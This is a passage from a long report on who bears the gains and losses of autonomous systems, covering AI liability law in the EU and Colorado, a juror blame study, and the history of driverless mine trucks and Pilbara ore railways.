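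In the wall example, the developer would owe the neighbours the missing $20,000, so they would be fully compensated. The developer would also have a reason to improve its system or to charge more to customers without assets. But the company would still have only $22,000 at stake, so it would not check. Making the developer cover the shortfall therefore works better for risks that the developer can reduce than for risks that depend on how carefully the customer uses the product. It also fails if the developer is a start-up with little money. Regulation in advance, such as a licence or compulsory insurance, may then be necessary.

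### Who chooses the supervision, and who gains from it

A developer can influence who pays through the design of its product. De Chiara and colleagues describe Chen and Hua (2024) as examining a firm that chooses both how much to invest in safety and how much control to leave to the user. The wall example can illustrate why these choices are connected. Suppose the developer pays for damage if its system decides alone, while the company pays if the product requires an employee to check every approval. At 80% accuracy and with $200 checks, the joint gain per wall is about $5,420 for the supervised version and $5,340 for the autonomous one. If buyers know how accurate the system is, the developer can earn more from the supervised version, after allowing for damages, and will sell that one. Above about 87% accuracy, it will sell the autonomous version instead.

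An owner who bore every loss would also stop checking at that point. So liability for autonomous use need not delay autonomy longer than is sensible. But this result holds only if the employee checks properly. A developer could also require approval mainly to shift the damages to its customer, and a customer with few assets might click "approve" every time. De Chiara and his co-authors note that some developers already publish disclaimers urging users to verify the models' output, which may relieve the developers of some legal responsibility.

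Doctors often have the opposite problem from the property company. They may be liable for using AI but get little of the benefit. Dai and Singh (2025) study how liability and insurance reimbursement affect whether doctors use AI as an aid in clinical care. A patient might sue a doctor for following bad advice from an AI, or for ignoring good advice. If the doctor follows good advice, the patient recovers and the hospital or the insurer may save money.

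For example, suppose that an AI second opinion is worth $300 to a patient and saves the hospital $50 but adds $20 to the doctor's expected liability and unpaid work. The doctor has no financial reason to ask for it, although the three together would gain $330. An insurer could change that by paying the doctor $25 for each second opinion. The hospital could also bear the doctor's costs itself and still be $30 better off. This fits the claim that adoption becomes more attractive when the same organization receives the savings and bears the losses. But the hospital goes ahead because it receives savings that the doctor didn't, and it accepts the losses only to get those savings.

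The legal scholar Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, considers this kind of gap one of the few ways AI differs from ordinary products. Herbosch argues that tort law, the law of compensation for harm, can deal with most AI systems with modest changes, and that the distinctive difficulties arise with very complex systems and with those that largely benefit people other than the party using them. If the law makes that party pay for all the harm while others keep the benefits, it can discourage worthwhile uses.

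### How current law divides the loss

European law is about to put more of the loss on developers. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules on defective products. Member states must put it into national law by December 9, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. The directive's recitals treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *EU* explains. A developer can therefore be liable without being at fault, but only if the product is defective.

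According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), the directive will make a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand strictly liable for harm to people but not for lost money. JPMorgan leaves the losses from its AI agent with the client. A client who keeps an agent's gains and bears its losses is in much the same position as the mining company with its own trucks, except that the client may know far less about how the system works.

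The EU also considered making it easier to sue operators. According to De Chiara and his co-authors, a proposed AI Liability Directive would have presumed that operators were at fault for a broad range of damage, but the EU withdrew it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring back AI liability rules. For now, a claim against an operator mostly depends on each country's ordinary law. In terms of the model, Europe is moving towards developer liability but has not settled how much operators should have at stake, and therefore how much reason they have to supervise.

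Colorado has chosen to divide the loss according to fault. The law it passed in 2026 covers software that materially influences important decisions about people, in areas including jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). If someone sues for unlawful discrimination over such a decision, the court divides fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each contributed. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the software in a way the developer intended, documented, advertised or agreed to. The fault-sharing rule applies only to discrimination claims, so it wouldn't help a neighbour harmed by a falling wall.

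Neither company can use a contract to shift liability for its own discriminatory acts to the other, although both may buy insurance. This ban prevents an indemnity from undoing the court's division of the loss. The law is expected to take effect on January 1, 2027. A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Arnold & Porter (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law may override it.

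Under relative fault, an employer's share of the damages should depend on what it did. If courts assign most of the fault to employers that didn't review an AI's rejections of job applicants, and little to those that did, employers will have a strong reason to keep a reviewer. But they may keep one mainly for show, as under the rule that excuses any operator who checked, so the effect on supervision depends on how well courts can tell a careful review from a cursory one. If courts instead always gave each company about half of the blame, supervision could weaken. An employer facing only half the damages might stop reviewing the rejections, like the property company with $22,000 at stake.

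Europe and Colorado also differ in what happens if one of the companies can't pay. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect all the damages owed from any one of the responsible parties. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the victim of a $100,000 injury is 1% at fault, a rich defendant is 1% at fault and a poor one is 98% at fault. The victim can collect $99,000 from the rich defendant. If each defendant owed only its own share, the rich one would owe $1,000 and the victim might never collect the other $98,000. The EU directive requires joint and several liability where several businesses are liable for the same damage. Colorado's law doesn't expand it beyond what existing law allows.

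### How jurors divide the blame

Rules based on fault also depend on who decides fault, which in an American trial is often a jury. Nguyen and colleagues tested how ordinary people divide blame when an AI system is involved. They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each one two of four stories, which were about a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. They call the company that offers the AI system the deployer, and the person who gives it instructions the user.

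Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. The researchers then told them that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. Of the 190 participants who answered enough comprehension questions correctly in both stories, 69 (36%) had blamed the AI at least once. Blaming the AI was more common in the stories about the manuscript and the data, where the deployer had helped cause the harm.

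Three participants started with the same division for the leaked manuscript: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One of them later moved all of the AI's 15% to the deployer. Another ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the deployer and 45% for the user. If the injury were worth $100,000 and each party owed only its own share, the deployer would pay $55,000 under the first revised division and $30,000 under the second. If the user had no money, the victim would receive only the deployer's payment.

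Nguyen and his co-authors call this blame leakage. Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71, or 73%, moved a noticeable part of its share to the victim, the user or both. Counting leakage this way assumes that the deployer should absorb everything, which is debatable, especially in the two stories written so that the deployer hadn't contributed to the harm. A more neutral comparison increases everyone's share in proportion, which is how American courts usually divide the share of a party that can't pay. By that standard, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers, or 27%.

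The participants answered alone instead of deliberating as a jury would, and fewer than 100 answers can't establish how often this would happen in court. Still, a company that offers an AI system may reasonably expect to bear less of the loss than its role would suggest, because some jurors will blame the machine and then shift part of that blame to the person who used it or the person it harmed. That would make uses among strangers somewhat cheaper for the company than the law alone would indicate.

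In the last part of the experiment, the researchers explained the financial consequences of different legal rules, using a calculator that showed who would pay what. Some rules have a sharp threshold. For example, a victim who is 50% at fault may receive nothing, while one who is 49% at fault receives about half. Participants could have adjusted their findings to help the victim over such a threshold, but few did. Only 10 of 258 answers crossed one, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who hadn't heard about the threshold. Across all the rules, the researchers estimated that explaining a threshold made an outcome on the victim's side of it 3.9 percentage points more likely (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

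Nguyen and his co-authors conclude that American states could safely introduce joint and several liability for companies and users who carelessly deploy or use generative AI, since jurors seem unlikely to invent fault just to make a company with money pay. The victim could then collect from the company even if jurors had moved some of the blame to a user who couldn't pay. Joint and several liability would not help in the 23 answers where the AI's share of the blame moved only to the victim.

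## Why did mines run driverless trucks before public roads did?

When one company owns most of what could be damaged, it matters less how the law divides losses between developer, operator and user. Large open-pit mines are close to this situation, and they ran whole fleets of driverless trucks years before any city did. That fits the claim that autonomy comes first where one party takes both the gains and the losses, but it also fits other explanations. Comparing mines with each other is more informative than comparing mines with streets.

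### From one trial to thousands of trucks

Komatsu, a Japanese equipment maker, began testing driverless haul trucks in 2005 at Radomiro Tomic, a copper mine owned by Chile's state mining company, Codelco. The first commercial use followed in January 2008 at another Codelco mine, Gabriela Mistral, according to International Mining's *Komatsu outlines past and future of its Autonomous Haulage System* (2018). Komatsu (2018) lists the second commercial use as late 2008, at a Rio Tinto iron ore mine in Western Australia.

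These early deployments may not have been routine. In its annual report for 2008, Codelco still described autonomous transport as something to develop and evaluate. According to a Rio Tinto timeline (2014), the company tested driverless trucks in one pit in 2009 and 2010 and began deploying them in 2012. iTnews' *Rio Tinto prepares mine for driverless trucks* reports that Rio's five trucks had covered about 570,000 km over 897 days by the end of the trial phase. According to Mining Monthly, Rio's driverless trucks carried only waste rock until ten trucks began hauling ore at the Yandicoogina mine.

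The first mine to move all its ore in driverless trucks was probably Codelco's Gabriela Mistral, in 2010. Codelco's *Memoria Anual 2023* (2024) records that Gabriela Mistral became a division of the company that year and the first to operate with 100% autonomous trucks. "The first" could mean only the first within Codelco, but a University of Chile thesis, *Evaluación económica camiones autónomos vs convencionales*, describes what appears to be the same mine as the first in the world. Rio Tinto's Yandicoogina and Nammuldi appear to have been the first iron ore mines to make the change, in October 2015. MINE Magazine's *Autonomous mining* names them as the first mines overall and gives the year as 2016, but Automotive Fleet's *Australian Mines Operating All-Driverless Truck Fleets* (2015) had already covered their change on October 23, 2015.

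Driverless fleets stayed small for years. Rio had 69 driverless trucks at three mines when two of them went fully driverless, according to CIM Magazine, and Komatsu's *Autonomous Haulage System* reports just over 100 of the company's driverless trucks worldwide at the end of 2017. Growth has been much faster since then, especially in China.

| Date | Worldwide | Australia | China |
|---|---|---|---|
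| 2022 | 1,070 | 706 | — |
| July 2024 | 2,080 | 927 | 562 |
| July 2025 | 3,832 | 1,024 | 2,090 |
| July 2026 | 5,684 | — | 3,843 |

The 2022 figures come from Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues (2024), in *Human Aspects of Automation and New Technology in Mining*, and the 2024 and 2025 figures come from the trade site Mining Technology. The latest figures are from GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) and include trucks that are ready for autonomy but may still have drivers.

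Counts for a single company also differ. The BBC's *Up close with the 300 tonne driverless trucks* (2024) reports that Rio Tinto has more than 360 self-driving trucks in the Pilbara, Western Australia's iron ore region, or about 84% of its fleet there. Mining Technology reports 305 for Rio in July 2025. For China, the industry site CNMRA reports about 4,100 deliveries, but that figure includes test vehicles and doesn't show how many trucks are still running.

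### How the trucks work and what the owner gains

A driverless haul truck follows a route the mine has already mapped and uses satellite positioning to stay on it. A central system assigns the route and sends the truck the location, speed and direction of the other vehicles in the pit. Lasers and radar at the front and rear detect things that aren't on the map, such as a rock that has fallen off another truck.

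People can enter the area only if the system can track them. When the BBC's reporter visited Rio's Greater Nammuldi mine, the company car had to carry high-accuracy GPS. Before the car passed the gate, its occupants logged on and a controller confirmed by radio that the car was visible. The software then put a virtual bubble around the car, and trucks slowed or stopped to keep their distance. A screen in the car displayed "permission lines", which mark each truck's upcoming route. Every vehicle also has an emergency button that can stop the system.

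The controllers work in Perth, about 1,500 km away, and there is roughly one for every 25 trucks. CiDi, the Chinese supplier, reports about one supervisor per 100 trucks at some sites, according to Pitts. One person cannot watch that many trucks continuously, so the trucks drive themselves, although people still plan their routes and step in when they get stuck.

Keeping people out of autonomous pits is expensive. The head of a company that makes solar-panel cleaning robots told S&P Global (2023) that mines have to restrict production to let cleaners reach panels inside those pits. The executive was selling an alternative to human cleaners, but the trade-off between access and production is real, and the mining company bears it.

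The mining company also gets most of the benefit. Matthew Holcz, who runs Rio Tinto's Pilbara mines, estimates that automation has raised productivity by about 15%, largely because trucks don't stop for breaks or shift changes. Observers estimate that Rio has spent several billion dollars on automation in the Pilbara. A company that owned only the trucks might not recover an investment like that, because much of the gain comes from selling the extra ore.

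The effects on workers are mixed. Rio says that nobody has lost a job to automation, and former drivers now work as controllers or operate other machines. Shane Roulstone of the Western Mine Workers Alliance, a union body, praises some of Rio's safety procedures but expects job losses once there are fewer places to move people to.

### Is a mining company a single actor?

The phrase "single actor" fits a collision between two driverless trucks well. In March 2019, after heavy rain, an empty truck in a Western Australian pit slid out of its lane and hit a loaded one. Nobody was at risk of injury, and the mine suspended autonomous operations. Unless an insurer or the manufacturer had agreed to share the cost, the mining company would have paid for the repairs and the lost output. By contrast, in *Autonomous mining's next challenge*, Cooper describes how more than 100 Baidu robotaxis reportedly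 stopped working in Wuhan in April 2026, disrupting traffic for other people.

The phrase fits less well when someone gets hurt. On July 24, 2026, a haul truck and a light vehicle collided at Peak Downs, a Queensland coal mine run by an alliance of BHP and Mitsubishi. The light vehicle's passenger died and its driver was injured, while the haul truck's driver was unhurt, according to Resources Safety & Health Queensland's *Fatal accident involving light vehicle at coal mine*. The mine shut down, InDaily Queensland's *Qld mine shut down after worker dies* (2026) reports. The truck had a driver, so the accident is not evidence about automation, but it shows how losses are spread at a mine. The owners lost production, while the worst loss fell on a man who worked for Thiess, a contractor that supplies labour to the mine, according to Mining and Energy Union's *Tragedy strikes at Peak Downs*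 (2026).

Contractors are common even at Codelco, the first company to run an all-driverless mine. In 2005, when the trials began, it had 17,880 employees and 24,951 contract workers in operations and services.

At some mines, a contractor does all the digging and hauling. Macmahon does this at Byerwen, a Queensland coal mine that QCoal and JFE Steel own jointly, according to The Market Online and The Nightly's *Byerwen mine*. After a fatal collision between a light vehicle and a dump truck, the owners suspended operations and the regulator separately halted the use of heavy vehicles. In a stoppage like that, the owners lose ore and the contractor may lose fees, depending on the contract. A contractor considering driverless trucks there would have to agree with the owners on how to divide the savings and the cost of a stoppage.

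The equipment maker often stays involved long after the sale. When Rio agreed to convert 19 trucks at its Marandoo mine, Caterpillar (2017) announced that it and its local dealer would continue to help manage and support the autonomous fleet. If a software fault stopped those trucks, Rio would lose the output, but Caterpillar might be the company that could have prevented the fault.

Managers within one company can also have different incentives. Autonomous trucks closely follow the mine's long-term extraction plan, but managers may have monthly or quarterly targets. In Minería Chilena's *Camiones mineros gigantes en tamaño y relevancia* (2014), a specialist named Reyes-Jara explains that mines sometimes switch off a truck's autonomy and have someone drive it to richer ore to meet the quota. Mining this ore earlier than planned changes the value of the company's reserves. The owner eventually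 bears that loss, but the manager who ordered the change may not.

### Are mines safer without drivers?

The best-documented accident shows how a system can fail without any fault in the truck's sensors. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a night shift at an open pit in Western Australia when a controller directed a driverless truck to turn right and loop around to line up under an excavator. The intersection existed in the control system, but nobody had signposted it or marked it on the ground. The driver of an oncoming water cart didn't know the truck's assigned path and tried to get out of the way too late. The truck, travelling at about 40 km/h, detected the cart but could not stop in time. The driver received minor injuries, and the truck was badly damaged.

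WorkSafe WA listed two contributory causes. The mine's process for planning and assigning roads was inadequate, and the driver was not fully aware of the truck's intended path, even though the cart had a display for monitoring it. The mine's operator could fix both problems and, if it owned the truck, had to pay for the repair, but the driver was the one injured.

Burgess-Limerick and colleagues reviewed this accident, which happened in August 2014, along with the regulator's other summaries of incidents involving autonomous haul trucks. There were 53 between January 2010 and May 2021. In 18 of them, a vehicle with a driver entered the path of an autonomous truck, and seven of those ended in a collision. In ten, a truck lost traction on a wet road. The summaries don't give the trucks' working hours, so they can't be used to calculate an accident rate.

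Comparisons with ordinary trucks strongly favour automation. At BHP's Jimblebar mine, the incident rate for haul trucks, with and without drivers, fell by more than 90% over the four years in which BHP introduced autonomous trucks. Rio Tinto has reported roughly a tenth as many near-collisions at its autonomous sites as at its manual ones. Both results rely on the companies' own records. Jimblebar was also a new mine, so some of the improvement could have come from staff learning the site, but that is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

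Automation also creates new dangers. In one incident, the driver of a light vehicle failed to give way at an intersection and passed within 10 metres of an autonomous truck that had braked to a stop. Burgess-Limerick and his co-authors suspect that the driver trusted the truck to stop, which it might not have been able to do on a wet road.

These figures fit the view that safety decides which uses come first. Taking the driver out of a haul truck removes one of the few people it could hurt, while a driverless car on a city street can still hurt pedestrians. But most of the evidence appeared after the trucks were in use. Codelco and Rio could expect safety to improve, but they had to risk their own trucks and workers to find out.

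### Simple sites or single owners?

A sceptic could argue that ownership had little to do with why mines automated first. Nobody lives at Greater Nammuldi, and only about 400 people, all flown in, work there at a time. The trucks repeat the same kinds of trips day and night, far from cyclists and children. Skilled drivers were scarce when Rio ordered its first large fleet. Under those conditions, almost any operator would want to automate early, whoever had to pay for the crashes.

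Albert Hu, the chief executive of CiDi, told Cooper that mining is more complex than carrying passengers by road, because the terrain keeps changing and each decision has to suit the whole fleet. Hu sells mining systems, so he has a reason to stress the difficulty, but mines are not naturally simple. The company that runs a mine makes it simpler by fencing off an area, mapping its roads and requiring every vehicle to carry GPS. A city could not exert that much control over everyone who uses its streets.

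Mines were therefore technically easier partly because the owner controlled the site. But that advantage comes more from the owner's power to give orders than from who pays for accidents, since an operator with the same power could arrange a site in the same way even if somebody else covered the losses. The owner's control also makes the mine a poor comparison for the road, because the claim is about uses with comparable technology. A truck that relied on mapped routes and on knowing the position of every nearby vehicle could not have coped with a public street in 2008. Kodiak's trucks in Texas are a fairer test because the company developed them for highways.

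Codelco's mines show that technical difficulty can delay driverless trucks even when the owner is the same. Codelco was running a fleet of them at Gabriela Mistral by about 2010, but at El Teniente, a group of underground mines, it had only three in 2021 and planned to add four, according to Codelco (2022). Satellite positioning doesn't work underground, and Pitts also mentions confined intersections and communications as obstacles. Getting people out of underground mines would protect them from rock falls and diesel fumes as well as collisions, so neither ownership nor the possible safety benefit was enough to bring these trucks in early. The delay was smaller for underground loaders, which are among the most common kinds of automated mining equipment, though many are only semi-autonomous.

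Quarries are open to the sky, closed to the public and often run by a single company, so if either ownership or simplicity explains why mines automated early, quarries should have done so too. Yet large orders for driverless systems in quarries are recent. Mining Technology reports that Heidelberg Materials, a building materials company, has agreed to put Pronto AI's system on more than 100 trucks over three years. Caterpillar is also entering this market, with a deployment at Luck Stone's Bull Run plant in Virginia.

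Cost is the most likely reason for the delay. A control system, a radio network and trained staff are easier to pay for with 100 trucks than with five. Small mines face this problem even if their owners bear every gain and loss. Costs appear to be falling, since only about 20 of the more than 130 Chinese mining areas in CNMRA's figures have 50 or more autonomous vehicles. But some of the smaller fleets may be at large mines, which can convert a few trucks at a time.

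High wages are not essential for adoption. China now has about two thirds of the world's autonomous haul trucks, although its drivers generally earn much less than Australia's. A shortage of workers may matter more than their pay. Davis Polk's *EACON HK$2.64 billion Hong Kong IPO* describes EACON, another Chinese supplier, as designing its systems for large open pits with limited labour and strict safety requirements. Government policy is also part of the explanation. Hu says the Chinese government sets targets for driverless technology in mining, including the share a region should reach by a certain year. Such targets could speed up adoption regardless of who bears the losses.

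The most direct test of whether ownership matters is a mine where the owner, the haulage contractor and the software developer are separate companies. At the Mulgarrie gold mine in Western Australia, Norton Gold Fields is the owner, Thiess is the contractor and EACON is the developer. EACON (2026) announced that a truck there began test runs without a safety driver in January 2026, 18 years after Komatsu's first commercial deployment. According to Pitts, six trucks have since moved to night-shift production.

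That long delay fits the claim, but Mulgarrie isn't a clean test. EACON had to convert used trucks, and nobody had converted a haul truck to run autonomously until 2017, according to *Rio Tinto speeds up driverless fleet expansion in Australia*. The companies also aren't fully separate. Zijin Mining owns Norton and, according to Caixin Global (2025), is a shareholder in EACON, so it can profit from the software as well as the gold.

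China's experience is stronger evidence against the idea that one company has to do everything. More than 70 firms there develop autonomous driving for mines, including a subsidiary of a large contractor, China Railway 19th Bureau. EACON alone has equipped over 1,800 trucks, many of them at mines owned by other companies. Some sites are also open to ordinary traffic. At one coal mine, 56 of CiDi's trucks shared the roads with about 500 vehicles driven by people.

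How much this weakens the claim depends on the contracts. If a mine buys EACON's software and runs the trucks itself, the mine still bears most of the losses, as Codelco did with Komatsu's trucks. If an outside haulage firm owns the trucks and charges by the tonne, the firm bears the cost of wrecked trucks, while the mine loses output when they stop. Counts of trucks by country or manufacturer don't distinguish between these arrangements. So the rapid growth of driverless trucks in China shows that the developer and the mine can be different companies, but not that autonomy spreads just as quickly when the losses are divided.

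Ownership may also have mattered because it let companies start without waiting for new rules. Rio did not need the consent of thousands of strangers before it sent out its first trucks. It began its full deployment in 2012, three years before Western Australia published its code of practice for autonomous mining. New South Wales followed with guidelines in 2020 and Queensland in 2022, according to MINE Magazine. Mining companies still had to obey general safety law, and regulators could halt work at a pit after an accident, as they did with heavy vehicles at Byerwen.

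## Why do some railways run without drivers while most do not?

Rails steer the train, so an automated system mostly has to start it, stop it and detect what is on the track ahead. Trains are much the same from one railway to the next, but railways differ widely in who owns the track, who else uses it and whose consent they need. This makes it easier to separate the effects of ownership from those of technical difficulty than it was with mines.

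Engineers distinguish four grades of automation, set out in the *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* (2020) by UITP, the international association of public transport.

| Grade | Starting and stopping | Closing the doors | Handling disruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoA1 | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| GoA2 | Automatic | Driver | Driver |
| GoA3 | Automatic | Attendant on board | Attendant on board |
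| GoA4 | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |

A GoA2 train drives itself between stations, and the driver is there mainly for the doors and emergencies. Only GoA4, or unattended train operation, requires no staff on board, so the railway needs another way to deal with a jammed door, a fire or a person on the track. At the end of 2018, 77% of stations on driverless metro lines had platform screen doors, which wall off the track until a train has stopped. The main alternative is a system that detects people on the track. Unattended trains also need signalling that keeps track of every train, and control-centre staff who can step in.

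The parties that gain, lose and decide differ between four kinds of railway:

| | City metro | Rio Tinto's ore railway | European main line | US freight main line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track | City or transport authority | Rio Tinto | Usually a state-owned track company | The railroad |
| Trains | Authority or operator | Rio Tinto | Several operators | Mostly the same railroad |
| Cargo | Passengers | Rio Tinto's ore | Passengers and customers' goods | Customers' goods |
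| Who gains from removing the driver | Authority or operator, depending on the contract; passengers, if trains run more often | Rio Tinto | Mainly the train operator | The railroad |
| Who bears an accident | Authority or operator; injured passengers | Rio Tinto; motorists at crossings | Train operator, track company, passengers, other delayed operators | The railroad; its crew; towns along the line |
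| Who can refuse | City, safety regulator, sometimes unions | Safety regulator | Track company, regulators, sometimes unions | Federal regulator; unions through their contracts |

### Metros went first

The Port Liner in Kobe, Japan, opened as a driverless line in 1981, and the metro in Lille, France, followed in 1983. By the end of 2023, 60 cities had at least one unattended line, up from 13 in 2000, according to UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025). Those lines totalled 2,279 km, or 11% of all metro lines. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro* (2026), a study by the metro operator RATP Dev, puts the current total at more than 2,300 km, of which about 1,000 km is in China.

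These dates count against the claim that autonomy comes first where one party takes both the gains and the losses. If that were so, Rio Tinto's trains should have gone driverless before metros, because they carry only the company's own ore, while a metro crash would mostly hurt passengers, who don't own the railway. But Rio Tinto's trains kept their drivers until 2018, 37 years after Kobe.

Closed track is a better explanation. UITP counts a railway as a metro only if it has the track to itself, so metros have no level crossings and no other companies' trains. Metro lines are also short, and driverless ones average about 20 km. A city that builds a new line can also design the stations, signals and trains together.

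A metro also does not always have a single party that takes the gains and losses. RATP Dev describes contracts under which the transport authority keeps the fares and pays the operator a fixed fee, and others under which the operator takes on the risk of low revenue. It finds that no contractual or financing model guarantees success. Decisions can be slow in projects with many parties, but cities have still built driverless lines under several of these arrangements.

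Having a single owner is also not enough to make a railway driverless. Most metros run on closed track under one body, yet 89% of the world's metro length had staff on board in 2023. Paris has driverless lines next to lines with drivers, under the same authority and operator. The main difference is that a new line can be driverless from the start, while engineers have to convert an old one at night or around passenger service. Nuremberg completed the first big conversion in 2009, and Paris converted Line 1 in 2012. UITP expected conversions to account for only about 7% of the growth in driverless lines over the following decade. Eric Peissel of the engineering firm WSP expects every metro line to become fully automated eventually. But in RATP Dev's study, he calls GoA3 an interesting step for old lines because it avoids the high cost of platform doors.

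The difficulty of conversion doesn't fully explain why most railways still have drivers either. From the end of 2020 to the end of 2023, metros grew by about 3,160 km worldwide, while driverless lines grew by only about 1,000 km. Some of the rest must have been extensions of lines that already had drivers. But the gain from removing drivers also varies, and it is largest on busy lines, where trains can run closer together and the operator can add more of them at short notice without finding more drivers. A quiet line needs the same doors and signals but benefits less from them.

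### Rio Tinto's ore trains

Business News' *First move on autonomous mines puts WA in driver's seat* reports that Rio Tinto started looking into driverless ore trains in 2006, dropped the idea during the financial crisis and revived it in 2011. Rio Tinto announced the project, AutoHaul, in 2012. The company already owned the mines, the railway and the ports in the Pilbara, so it could expect to get almost all of the benefit.

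Rio Tinto also bore the cost of the delays. Flannery's *Balancing the load*, a 2017 article for Mining Magazine, put the project's value at US$518 million. Rio's head of iron ore, Andrew Harding, admitted that the company had underestimated the mechanical work, and the software upgrades also caused trouble. Because of the delays, Rio shipped over 20 million tonnes less than the 350 million it had forecast, just as iron ore prices rose. The final cost was $940 million according to Rio Tinto, or $1.3 billion according to Business News, which is probably counting in Australian dollars.

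Rio Tinto's trains began to run in autonomous mode in early 2017, but with a driver on board. Later that year, one travelled 100 km with nobody in the cab, in a trial that staff from the Office of the National Rail Safety Regulator helped supervise, according to Mining Technology's *Rio Tinto completes trial run of autonomous rail programme*. When it received the regulator's accreditation in May 2018, Rio Tinto (2018) announced that about 65% of all train kilometres were in autonomous mode by the end of March. By the end of the year, the company had installed the software on its locomotives across about 1,700 km of track.

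Rio therefore kept paying drivers to watch the trains for more than a year after automatic operation began. Under the liability models discussed earlier, an owner who bears most of the losses should behave this way.

Lido Costa, the project's lead engineer, told Business News that the business case was safety and avoiding stops, so saving drivers' wages was apparently not the main reason for the project. A trip takes about 40 hours, so drivers had to relieve each other along the way, travelling 1.5 million km a year by road to do so. Driverless trains save about an hour per trip and travel 6% faster on average. Rio gets all of this benefit, whereas on a shared railway, part of the benefit of a train that doesn't stop would go to the operators of the trains behind it.

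Rio's driverless trucks were in routine use by about 2012, six years before its trains, although a train has no steering to automate. This may be partly because a company can convert one pit at a time to driverless trucks, while a driverless train needs working signals, radio and crossings all the way from the mine to the port. The trains also needed a rail regulator's approval.

### The public crossings

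The railway is private, but the public drives across it. *Rio Tinto's driverless train system was a world first in rail technology* (National Rail Skills Hub) counts 42 public level crossings on the driverless network, plus 61 gated crossings for farms, utilities and maintenance. *The use of lasers and other technology to improve level crossing safety* (Hughes, 2022), a presentation by a Rio Tinto engineer, counts 47 crossings with warning lights or barriers. A loaded train weighs about 37,000 tonnes and needs at least 700 metres to stop.

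These crossings should have prevented the project if the claim depended on keeping outsiders away. Motorists had no individual power to refuse, but the regulator could do so on their behalf, and Costa described persuading it as one of the biggest challenges. Rio took the regulator's officials on test runs early in development and paid independent assessors in Australia, France, Italy and England to judge the system's safety. It also upgraded every public crossing and set up working groups with landholders and utilities.

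Laser scanners now check the crossings for obstructions, and controllers in Perth can view the crossings on camera. Hughes describes a truck that stayed on a crossing too long, so the system stopped a train about 55 metres away. In another case, a vehicle drove around the barriers and the train braked automatically. The system can't help a driver who enters the crossing at the same moment as the train.

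A driver on the train couldn't do much in that situation either. Hughes notes that train drivers try to intervene but rarely succeed. ATSB (2024), a review by Australia's transport accident investigator, covered 49 collisions between trains and heavy vehicles at crossings. In at least 25, the train's horn failed to alert the vehicle's driver. Train crews can also be killed, as both drivers were in a collision with a truck in South Australia on New Year's Eve 2024, according to ONRSR, the rail regulator.

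The crossings are therefore a less severe test than they look. Trains with drivers already put motorists at risk, and removing the driver probably added little to that risk. The lasers may even have reduced it. Rio had to fear being blamed for a collision, and Hughes lists "public perception if train doesn't brake?" among the project's risks. A regulator could approve the change because Rio was willing to pay for protection the old trains never had and would keep enough of the savings to make that worthwhile.

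By 2022, the trains had run more than 30 million km without a driver, and Hughes reported no collision at a crossing. Accidents since then have mostly damaged Rio's own property. A train derailed on the line from the Gudai-Darri mine in September 2022. ICT Career's *Driverless train derails* reports that about 30 wagons came off the rails near Karratha in June 2023 and that some overturned along a road. An empty train derailed in February 2024. Mining & Quarry World reports that the derailments hurt nobody and that nobody has linked them to automation.

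The collision on May 13, 2024, is harder to separate from automation. A train sent to recover a broken-down loaded train ran into it. The impact derailed 22 wagons, according to Mining Monthly's *Rio Tinto in the clear with ATSB but ONRSR still on case*. Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision* (2024) reports the Mining and Energy Union's claim that someone had sent an override command to the wrong train. Rio suspended the override procedure but maintained that the system was safe. Both tracks reopened within a week.

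Rio said nobody had been near the accident, but the union said workers repairing the broken-down train had to flee after a mayday call. The state's water utility also had to consider whether the wreck endangered a drinking-water reservoir, and found no immediate threat, according to OHS Career's *Rio reviewing driverless derailment*.

### Neighbours that kept their drivers

Having one owner isn't enough to make a railway go driverless. BHP, Fortescue and Roy Hill also haul their own iron ore over their own railways in the Pilbara, but as of 2017 none had followed Rio. BHP had "no immediate plans to adopt driverless trains", Flannery reports, and after more than 18 months of trials Roy Hill couldn't say whether the technology was worth the investment. Fortescue preferred software that smooths a train's braking and acceleration, a kind of cruise control, because its chief executive, Nev Power,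 expected a much better return on it.

Fortescue already had 54 driverless trucks, so it was not generally wary of automation. It bore the gains and losses of both its trucks and its trains, and automated the ones it thought would pay. The cost of AutoHaul, Rio's driverless train system, may explain why others hesitated. Mining & Quarry World puts the fleet at about 50 trains, so the system cost nearly $19 million per train.

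BHP's trains still had drivers years later, and drivers did not prevent accidents. In March 2024, a tired driver ran into the back of another ore train in BHP's yard at Port Hedland, according to ATSB's *Poor quality sleep, stress contributed to early morning low-speed ore train collision* (2024). In a far worse accident in November 2018, a 42,500-tonne BHP train ran away and the company deliberately derailed it. The derailment destroyed 245 ore cars and 2 km of track, according to ATSB's *Ore train runaway and derailment highlights the importance of change management* (2022). BHP had a clear financial interest in preventing another such accident, but it still kept drivers.

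Even Rio kept drivers on some trains. One of its bauxite trains near Weipa, in Queensland, had a driver when it hit stationary wagons in September 2019. That line is much shorter, so Rio didn't have to ferry relief drivers across the desert and had less to gain from automation.

The Pilbara is the best available test of whether single ownership is enough to make a railway driverless, because the four companies there have similar cargo, climate, regulation and trains. Only one of them went driverless, with a system called AutoHaul. Having a single owner made AutoHaul easier to organize, but whether it went ahead depended on the expected return.

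### Main lines

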